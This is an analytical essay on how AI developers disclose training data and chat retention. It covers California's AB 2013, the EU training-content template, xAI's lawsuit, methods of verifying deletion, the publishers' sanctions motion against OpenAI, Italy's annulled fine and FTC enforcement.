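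Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the full METR report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably improving at "around twice the rate" seen from March 2024 to October 2025. White also accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

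The case for secrecy is stronger here than usual. If the removed passages explain how to do AI research faster, publishing them could speed up the race that worries METR, so a company that wants its rivals to slow down has a public reason as well as a private one to withhold them. But this argument applies much less to showing the report to a few people bound to keep it confidential, as Anthropic had already done with METR and as the European code requires for the AI Office.

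Byrne (2026) made this point in a reply the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Even an unredacted risk report would not settle everything for the committee. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control. On that view, the full report is still largely a record of the company's judgement. A statement about training on conversations is far easier to check, since a dataset either contains the chats of people who had refused or it doesn't.

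## Public summaries of training data

California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of where they got their models' training data, roughly how much they used and how they processed it before training. These laws list the topics the summaries must cover, whereas model cards began as voluntary documents. Unlike a privacy policy, a summary covers all the training data, of which one user's chats would be a tiny share, and gives that user no rights over it. Like a system card, it describes work already done, so the developer could state as a fact whether a model was trained on users' conversations.

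### California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and the first disclosures were due on 1 January 2026. The law's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), covers any person, company or public agency that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. The developer must post documentation on its website before each release and before any update that materially changes the system, such as retraining. The duty also applies to free services and to systems released since January 2022.

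The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or aircraft operation, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises businesses that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law applies to them. A start-up that retrains a model to explain blood tests to the public would probably have to publish a summary. A hospital that did the same for its own doctors would not have to, because the law does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public.

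The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least twelve items. OpenAI deals with them in five short paragraphs, on one help page for all its systems. In late 2026 its answers were:

| What the law asks | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand "human language and the world" |
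| Number of data points, if necessary as a range | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Is any of it under copyright, trademark or patent? | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| Did the developer buy or license it? | Some comes through partners, on unstated terms |
| Does it include personal information? | Some "may" |
| Does it include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers? | Some "may" |
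| Did the developer clean or process it, and why? | Steps to reduce personal information, and unnamed techniques to improve performance |
| When did the developer collect it? | From about 2018 until now |
| When did the developer first use it? | 2021 |
| Did the developer use synthetic data, which software generates? | Yes |

The question about personal information calls for a yes or a no. OpenAI answers "may", but it could probably have said yes, since it lists users among its sources and filters its data to reduce personal details. The date it gives for first use is also odd, because OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in 2020. It may have counted only the systems that the law covers, but it doesn't explain the date. ChatGPT users can learn from the page that OpenAI develops its systems partly with information from users, but not whether that includes the model they are using, because the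 same text covers all the systems.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both described their training data broadly, without detail about particular datasets. Goodwin thought other developers had been waiting to see these two disclosures and would probably follow their example. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, concluded from the style of Anthropic's text that a chatbot had written all of it. That wouldn't make the text inaccurate, but it would suggest that nobody at the company spent long on it.

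Conventus Law points out that California's legislature left "high-level" undefined and set no penalty. The state can probably still enforce the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. Suing a company that published nothing should be fairly simple, but one that published five vague paragraphs can reply that the law required only something high-level.

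### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including free and open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. The documentation form in the EU's code of practice, by contrast, goes to regulators rather than the public.

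The first of the template's three sections identifies the developer and the model and gives the amount of training data in broad ranges. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The third section covers how the developer honors copyright holders' refusals to have their work used for training, and how it removes illegal content.

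The second section lists the sources, and how much a developer must reveal depends on the source:

- **Public datasets.** The developer must name and link every large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images.
- **Websites it crawled.** It must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small firms may list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
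- **Licensed data.** It states only whether it has such deals and for which media.
- **Other private datasets.** It names them only if the public already knows of them, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **User data.** It answers yes or no to two questions: whether it trained the model on people's interactions with that model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used other products, it describes them in general terms and ticks the media involved.

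The European Commission calls the information on users "minimal". Its template does not require developers to state when users wrote their messages, how many messages they used, which settings applied or what they removed. Yet in its notice, the Commission gives data protection as one reason for the summary and suggests that the summary may help users understand how companies used their data. The Commission recommends that a developer tell website owners on request whether it scraped a site missing from the list, but makes no similar recommendation for people who want to know about their chats.

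The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the summary must be public by the day the model goes on the EU market. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has been able to act on breaches and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Two summaries compared

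OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), both from the summer of 2026, show how differently developers complete the same form. The Swiss summary covers version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra, 2 September 2026 | Apertus 1.5, 17 July 2026 |
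|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | The same range, with a figure of 17 trillion |
| Latest data | "Some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" | 28 April 2026, for pre-training |
| Large public datasets | One, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 18, with links and licences |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no, but a box marked "Other" that is not in the template | No |
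| Other private datasets | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | No |
| Own web crawling | Yes, by a program called GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Yes, with no details |
| Main websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent archives, but no names | Blank |
| Interactions with this model | No | No |
| Data from other products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex | No |
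| Synthetic data | Yes, from three named OpenAI models and some unnamed ones | Yes, with no details |

The Apertus summary is far more informative about datasets, but the institute ticked "yes" for crawling and left out all the details that should follow. A reader can't tell whether it crawled the web itself or used only collections that others had crawled, in which case it should have ticked "no". OpenAI completed more of the crawling fields but omitted the list of domain names, which the template requires. It also gave a start date for its crawling more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015, probably because it included older archives made by others, which belong in another field.

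The institute behind Apertus did not train on its users' chats, and it publishes its list of pre-training datasets, so outsiders can look for evidence to the contrary. This applies only to chats on the institute's own services. A chatbot conversation that someone posted on a public website could still be in the web data.

OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra is easy to misread because OpenAI ticked "no" for "user input and prompts" but "yes" in the next row, which covers other products. The "no" is unsurprising, since the public could not use the model until 3 September, the day after OpenAI completed the form. The "yes" matters more to ChatGPT users. In the explanation beside it, OpenAI is less definite, writing only that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", subject to users' settings and opt-outs.

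Suppose the woman with the blood-test report had asked ChatGPT about it in May 2026, with the training setting on. She could learn from the summary that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on data from its other products, probably including ChatGPT, but not whether that data included her question or even any chats from May. The August date does not settle this, because OpenAI applies it only to "some data". If she had asked in December, after the release, her question could still go into a later version, because OpenAI's summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The template requires an update at least every six months if further training changes what the summary should contain.

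Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is clearer on this point. It states that "we use data collected from users" and gives chats with the Gemini apps as an example. It gives no dates or amounts either, and it names no public datasets or websites.

### How many companies publish one

In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive, and the European duty to publish summaries did not immediately change that. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models without a meaningful summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a systematic search in January 2026 found no summaries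 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They found five documents from other developers and scored them on 242 small questions, such as whether the developer had given its name and contact details. Each answer earned full, half or no marks, and important questions counted for more. The first Apertus summary scored highest, with 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which the company had not labelled as the legal summary, scored 33%. In answer to a question about data sources, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the part on user data.

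The large companies published shortly before enforcement began. OpenAI's first summaries, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), are dated 29 and 30 July 2026. Google's is dated 2 July, although Gemini 3 Pro had been on the EU market since November 2025. The prospect of fines seems to have prompted these companies to publish, after eleven months in which the legal duty alone had not.

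By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had listed 80 summaries and graded 64 of them on its website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which continues the work of Blankvoort and colleagues. Apertus 1.5 got B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got C or C+ for transparency and C or lower for usefulness. The lab also cites a Euractiv news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

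The grades measure how well a company has completed the form, but not whether its answers are true, because the researchers do not have the companies' datasets. They also favour developers with simple data sources, as a company that used no customer data can complete that part of the form with two ticks. The lab lists another 46 models as lacking a summary, but this figure is preliminary and probably somewhat too high. The European Commission lets one summary cover several models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro summary includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which appears to be one of the 46.

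### xAI's case against California

xAI, the maker of Grok, sued California in late 2025 to stop the state enforcing AB 2013. As IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains, the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and xAI objects to having to describe how it builds Grok. Under the Fifth, the government must pay for property it takes, and xAI regards its choice of training data as a trade secret and therefore as property. It also argues, under the Fourteenth, that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must publish. On 16 January 2026 it asked a federal court to block enforcement against it during the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes its claim that the law would "eviscerate" the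 protection of trade secrets.

On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's training data disclosure law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to block a law this early in a case, a company has to show that it will probably win. Bernal criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land reports that the trade-secret claim was too abstract, because xAI had to show that the information the law would make it publish was secret and valuable.

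xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the proceedings before Bernal are on hold. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary protection, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins.

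The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law closely fits that interest. California argues that the summaries are factual information about a product, which a state can more easily require companies to disclose, and Bernal provisionally accepted a middle standard. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an account of the free-speech organisation's brief in the case, also favours a lighter test, on the grounds that people need such facts to make decisions as consumers and citizens. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is a reasonable worry, since many facts about a company would interest its customers.

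xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could reveal trade secrets by showing rivals what to collect. This would be persuasive if the law required xAI to name an obscure archive that competitors could then buy. But OpenAI complied by naming broad categories and a starting year, and the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* cites commentators at the Institute for Law & AI who think OpenAI's disclosure weakens xAI's claim. xAI has published a similarly broad disclosure, though it can't be certain that this is enough, because California has not ruled out enforcing the law against it.

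California defends AB 2013 partly by stressing how little detail it requires, but researchers criticise the law for the same reason. King and colleagues expected it to have limited effect because of its "high level summaries" and weak enforcement. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's statement that some of its data "may include personal information", because it is true whatever the datasets contain, but they can check the Apertus list by downloading the datasets. A commercial developer that published such a list would help its rivals as well as its critics, so disclosure does conflict with commercial interests when the data is bought or carefully selected.

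The case for secrecy is much weaker for users' conversations. A rival that learned how many ChatGPT conversations OpenAI used, and from which months, still could not collect them. Yet the European template requires less detail about user data than about crawled websites, and the twelve items California requires companies to disclose do not mention conversations. The template already has a field for the period of crawling and ranges for the amount of text, and the European Commission could add both to the part on user data.

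## Checking a disclosure and enforcing it

OpenAI ticked "yes" on the European form to declare that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on data from its other products, but nobody outside the company could check this against the datasets. Users likewise can't check whether a company deletes their data after 30 days as stated, or whether switching off training keeps their data out of it. A company's practice can differ from its statements even if nobody lied. A deletion program may have stopped running, or the person who wrote the help page may not have known that another team had made a copy of the data.

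Deletion is especially hard to check because it leaves nothing to look at. Finding one overdue chat can refute a promise to delete chats within 30 days, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the provider kept the promise, since a chat may remain in a database that nobody searched. The table ranks six ways of checking by how much they can reveal about deletion, starting with the weakest.

| Method | What it can show about deletion | Main limit |
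|---|---|---|
| Leak | That a company kept something it had not mentioned | Nobody can ask for one |
| Access request | That a chat is still linked to the user's account | It misses copies without the user's name |
| Certificate or audit | That a deletion process existed and ran on the dates sampled | The company chooses most of what the auditor examines |
| Lawsuit | What staff testify under oath and what the logs contain | It follows the parties' dispute, and much stays sealed |
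| Regulator's inspection | Whether a given chat remains in any system, including backups | It is rare and covers one moment |
| Verifiable software | That the program handling a message had no means of keeping it | It covers only that program |

A leak can reveal more than anything a company publishes, as the Project Lily documents did about human review. But years without a leak don't show that a company's disclosures are accurate, because its staff may just be discreet.

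In Europe and California, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. The woman with the blood-test report could delete her chat, wait two months and send such a request. A reply containing the chat would prove that the company had kept it, but a reply without it would show only that the company had not found it under her account. The GDPR generally excuses a company from giving access when it cannot tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies information that identifies the data. She could therefore try sending the exact text of her question and asking the company to search its de-identified copies for it. OpenAI's ability to run such searches later became an issue in The New York Times case.

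Many technology companies also hire an accounting firm to do a SOC 2 audit, an American type of audit that examines how a service company protects its customers' data. In the more thorough version, the auditor tests whether the company's controls worked over several months, usually by checking a sample. The audit must cover security, but the company decides whether to include privacy and which systems to include. A company with a SOC 2 badge on its website may therefore not have had its retention of consumer chats audited. The company normally shows the audit report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

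A data protection authority in Europe can demand access to a company's data, equipment and premises. It could open a test account, write a distinctive sentence in a chat, delete the chat, and on day 31 search for that sentence in the main systems, the safety logs and the backups. Anyone can create an account and delete a chat, but only an inspector can search the company's systems. Each test would cover only one account, so the authority would have to repeat it without warning.

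### Software that outsiders can verify

The other methods look for data after the company has received them. With a newer approach, a user's device checks before it sends anything that the server is running software built not to keep the message. Apple introduced the best-known version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. It works as follows:

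1. Apple computes a fingerprint of each version of its server software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It enters the fingerprint in a public log from which it cannot quietly remove entries.
2. Before the phone sends a request, the server reports which software it is running, and security hardware inside the server signs the report. Engineers call this an attestation.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers with a fingerprint in the log can read it.
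4. The server returns the answer and discards the request. Its software gives Apple's staff no remote login and has no general-purpose logging.
5. Apple publishes the software, so researchers can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and look for ways in which it could store or leak a request. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

This is much better evidence of deletion than a sentence in a privacy policy, because an outsider can examine the program that deletes the data. Users still have to trust Apple to some extent, since it designs the hardware that signs the reports and publishes readable source code for only part of the software. They also depend on researchers to examine the software.

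Meta announced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute, initially for some features on its Pixel phones, that November. Not all such systems use equally strong hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. An attacker could use those keys to forge attestations. The chip makers consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protection, but the company that users want to check has physical access to the servers.

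Ordinary chats with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not work this way. A chatbot with this design can still save history. Confer, released by Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, encrypts its users' history with keys that stay on their devices. Training and human review are bigger obstacles because both require the company to read the text. A provider could offer verifiable processing to users who have refused training, but it would also have to give up its readable safety logs or move its misuse checks inside the protected system.

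### The publishers' motion against OpenAI

The fullest public account of how OpenAI stores chats comes from its opponents in court. On 9 July 2026, The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked a federal court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence in their copyright cases, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Their account is one-sided, and the public copy of the motion omits much of the evidence behind it.

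The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that by June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details from them and built tools to search them for passages from publishers' articles. In May 2025, OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 contradicted that declaration. They had asked for 120 million chats but settled for a sample of 20 million, partly because OpenAI argued that each additional chat would add to the cost.

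A court order and OpenAI's own statements also support the publishers' claim that the collection exists. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text. The motion describes collections of 78 million and 10 million chats, which add up to that figure. OpenAI has not denied holding them. It told the court that the copies were not new data, because they came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample. In May it told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the larger collection since April 2025. The dispute is mainly over whether OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search.

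This also matters to ordinary users. OpenAI's retention page gives no end date for keeping chats that the company has already de-identified. If the publishers are right, one collection of such chats held 78 million of them seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Someone who deleted a chat in 2024 cannot tell whether a copy from 2023 survived, and OpenAI may not be able to tell them either if it cut the link between that copy and their account.

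The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of chats that users had deleted or had written with their history switched off. This looks like destruction of evidence in a copyright case, but it also gives users some of the best evidence so far that the delete button works. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that the company keeps material marked for deletion for 30 days, which matches its help page.

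According to the publishers, OpenAI kept deleting chats after the preservation order of May 2025 and had to replace more than a million in the agreed sample because they no longer existed. If so, OpenAI's statement to users that June about holding their deleted chats was not true of every chat. Judge Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was an open question about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". The publishers put the replaced chats at 10% of the sample, but their figures, about 5% for deletions and another 731,402 chats for a processing error, add up to nearer 9%.

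### Two descriptions of the same safeguard

In the same case, OpenAI gave two descriptions of how it protected the people whose chats it had to hand over. In a court memorandum of 10 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that its de-identification process was "not designed to remove information that is private but non-identifying". Its public page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, describes a process "intended to remove or mask PII [personally identifiable information] and other private information". The woman's cholesterol level is private but does not identify her, so a reader of the public page would expect OpenAI to have masked it, while a judge reading the memorandum would expect to find it in the sample.

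OpenAI wanted the court to think the process too weak to justify handing over the chats, but it wanted users to feel safe. The statements may also describe different versions of the process. On 15 December, OpenAI produced the sample after an AI redaction tool with extra layers had made 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. If the public page describes the December version, it needs a date and a correction, because the publishers now have a less protected version.

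On 5 January, District Judge Stein upheld the order to hand over the whole sample, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). He found the users' privacy interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case, partly because they had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. Long retention therefore weakened the company's argument that the chats were too private to produce. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much. OpenAI isn't the only provider in this position. It says on its page about the case that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit.

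OpenAI rejects the accusations. In its August reply, it called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine practices in heavily litigated cases (Mealey’s, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Microsoft, a co-defendant, also opposed the motion and feared that penalties against OpenAI would damage its own defence (Whitford, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*, 2026).

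OpenAI's page lists events in the case up to 30 October 2026 and does not mention a ruling on the motion, though the company might not report a defeat there. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which would settle issues without a trial.

Litigation gave the public facts that no help page contains, but few people could afford it. The Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies by July, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before this one. They were looking for their own articles, so nobody in the case has had a reason to ask whether a particular user's deleted chat is gone.

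### Italy's fine and its annulment

A regulator can ask that question without being a party to a lawsuit. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT, temporarily banning it in Italy in spring 2023 after a data breach on 20 March. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

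On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the findings in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026). On disclosure, the Garante found shortcomings in OpenAI's privacy policy under GDPR Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13, which cover transparency and the duty to inform. It also found that the company:

- had no legal ground for training its models on personal data;
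- had failed to notify it of the breach;
- had no system for verifying users' ages;
- had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

The Garante added an order for a six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled all of it on 18 March 2026. It relied only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that Italy had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main base in one EU country answers to that country's authority for services it offers across borders. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine.

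The Garante had sent Ireland the files on continuing infringements, but kept those on infringements it considered to have ended before February 2024. The court rejected this division. In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board had concluded that pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company establishes itself in the EU. The court also reasoned that a regulator cannot make its jurisdiction depend on whether an infringement has ended, because it would then have to examine the substance of the case before knowing whether it could hear it. Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

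This reading of the rules is hard to fault, and companies do benefit from having one regulator instead of dozens. But the court did not decide whether OpenAI's first privacy policy was adequate, so that question went unsettled for at least three years. The law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante that is in practice a defeat on the merits, although the allegations remain open. In March, the Garante was waiting for the court's written reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and the firm's account of 17 June mentions no appeal. The firm expected the Irish authority to take up the allegations but described no Irish decision on them.

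According to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, the Italian fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched. Its annulment leaves companies without a ruling on what Article 13 requires of a chatbot provider. The article also reports that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon a few days earlier. The court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

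Ireland has had more success without fines. In June 2024 its data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on the public posts of European adults. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In Italy, too, the temporary ban, unlike the fine, changed what users could read and refuse. Such pressure works quickly when a regulator can halt a product or delay its launch. It may be less useful against vague wording in a service that hundreds of millions of people already use, because few regulators would suspend such a service over a missing retention period.

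### Wider action in Europe and the United States

The day after the judgment in Rome, the European Data Protection Board announced that 25 national authorities would examine in 2026 how companies meet their duties to inform people. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), some authorities will open enforcement cases, and others will gather facts and then decide whether to go further. They plan to compare results in the second half of the year, before the Board adopts a joint report.

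The action covers many industries, and chatbots may get little attention. The authority in the German state of Brandenburg, for instance, is concentrating on recruitment agencies. But the joint report could help with AI providers if it includes the retention wording that the authorities rejected, since the same articles of the GDPR apply to all these companies.

In the United States, the FTC has enforced a company's specific promise to delete data. Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever, told users it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts, but the FTC found that it had kept them indefinitely. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, the FTC also made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy algorithms in a case about data collected illegally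 from children.

A model-deletion order covers the trained model, the seventh place where a message can end up and one that no user can clear. The penalty is heavy because the company loses the product of the training as well as the data. The FTC has not yet imposed one on a major chatbot provider. Its 2023 case against Amazon over the voice assistant Alexa ended with a $25 million penalty and a ban on improving products with data that people had asked Amazon to delete. According to the FTC, Amazon had left written transcripts of children's speech in some of its databases after parents asked it to delete them, a failure that took a federal investigation to establish.

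In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, but it lets the FTC compare the companies' published policies with their internal records.

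### Users' lawsuits and the defence of consent

Users have also gone to court. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, seeking to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent.

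OpenAI's reply to an earlier suit suggests how it may respond. A ChatGPT user had accused it in a federal court in California of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's August argument that all her claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". OpenAI argued that it expressly informs users in those documents that it may disclose information about their use of ChatGPT, including their prompts, to third parties.

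If courts accept this argument as it stands, vague wording helps a company in two ways. The phrase "may be disclosed to third parties" is almost impossible to prove false, and it could also count as permission for nearly any disclosure, whether to a hosting company that stores the data, a contractor who rates the answers or an advertising business that builds a profile. A user might accept the first two and refuse the third, but the phrase does not let her distinguish between them.

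OpenAI reasonably argues that companies cannot name every supplier in advance and that people should not be able to disown terms they have accepted. That justifies listing categories with examples, which OpenAI could easily do, but not treating a general phrase as consent to something the user would not have expected. American judges have sometimes refused to find consent in vague policies, including some whose wording Strahilevitz and Kugler used in their experiments.

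### Whether specific promises create accountability

Everalbum's case supports the view that a specific promise makes a company answerable, since the FTC could compare the promise to delete with photos that were still there. But the risk of being caught also gives companies a reason to stay vague. A comparison of expected costs shows how strong that reason is:

cost of a specific promise = chance of breaking it × chance that someone finds out × penalty

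cost of vague wording = chance of a penalty for vagueness × size of that penalty

As an invented example, suppose a provider thinks there is a 10% chance that it will fail this year to delete some chats within the 30 days it promised, that outsiders would discover the failure one time in 20, and that it would then pay €40 million. The promise costs it 0.1 × 0.05 × €40 million, or €200,000 on average. If nobody penalises vague wording, that wording costs nothing and a cautious lawyer will choose it. If regulators fined one in 20 providers that use vague wording €10 million each, vague wording would cost €500,000 on average and the lawyer would choose the promise. Fining vague wording could therefore lead providers to make specific promises.

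Better verification alone could give companies that choose their own wording more reason to avoid numbers. If access requests, audits and inspections doubled the chance of discovery, the specific promise would cost €400,000, while the vague wording would still cost nothing. Stronger checks therefore need to come with a duty to be specific.

Europe and California already require companies to state a retention period or usable criteria for setting one, and this duty is much easier to enforce than a promise. A regulator can prove a breach just by reading the policy, whereas proving that a company kept a chat too long requires access to its systems. The Garante fined OpenAI over its privacy policy without having to show that the company had broken a promise. But after the ruling in Rome, a lawyer advising an AI company could fairly put the likelihood of a penalty that stands close to zero, at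 least until Ireland decides a case or the 25 authorities act on what they find.

Courts could remove another advantage of vagueness by accepting a claim of consent only when the company has described the practice specifically enough for users to recognise it. A policy that mentions only "third parties" would then not excuse sending queries to an advertising company, and a precise description would become the company's best defence. This would need no new regulator, and it would matter most in the United States, where OpenAI is relying on consent now.

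Regulators could also punish honest mistakes less severely. A provider that discovered a failed deletion program, promptly told the affected users and erased the chats could face a smaller penalty than one that hid the failure. Leniency would have to be limited to companies that found the fault themselves and acted quickly, or the promise would again mean little. A standard form, like the one American banks use for privacy notices, would go further because companies could not choose their own wording. For each place where it keeps chats, a chatbot provider would have to enter a number of days or "no limit".

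Business customers can get specific terms without waiting for any of this, because they negotiate contracts and can switch providers. If a provider breaks such a contract, the customer can enforce the agreed terms and afford lawyers to do it. An individual user's only quick response to a broken promise is to leave, and her old chats stay with the provider under whatever terms apply to them.
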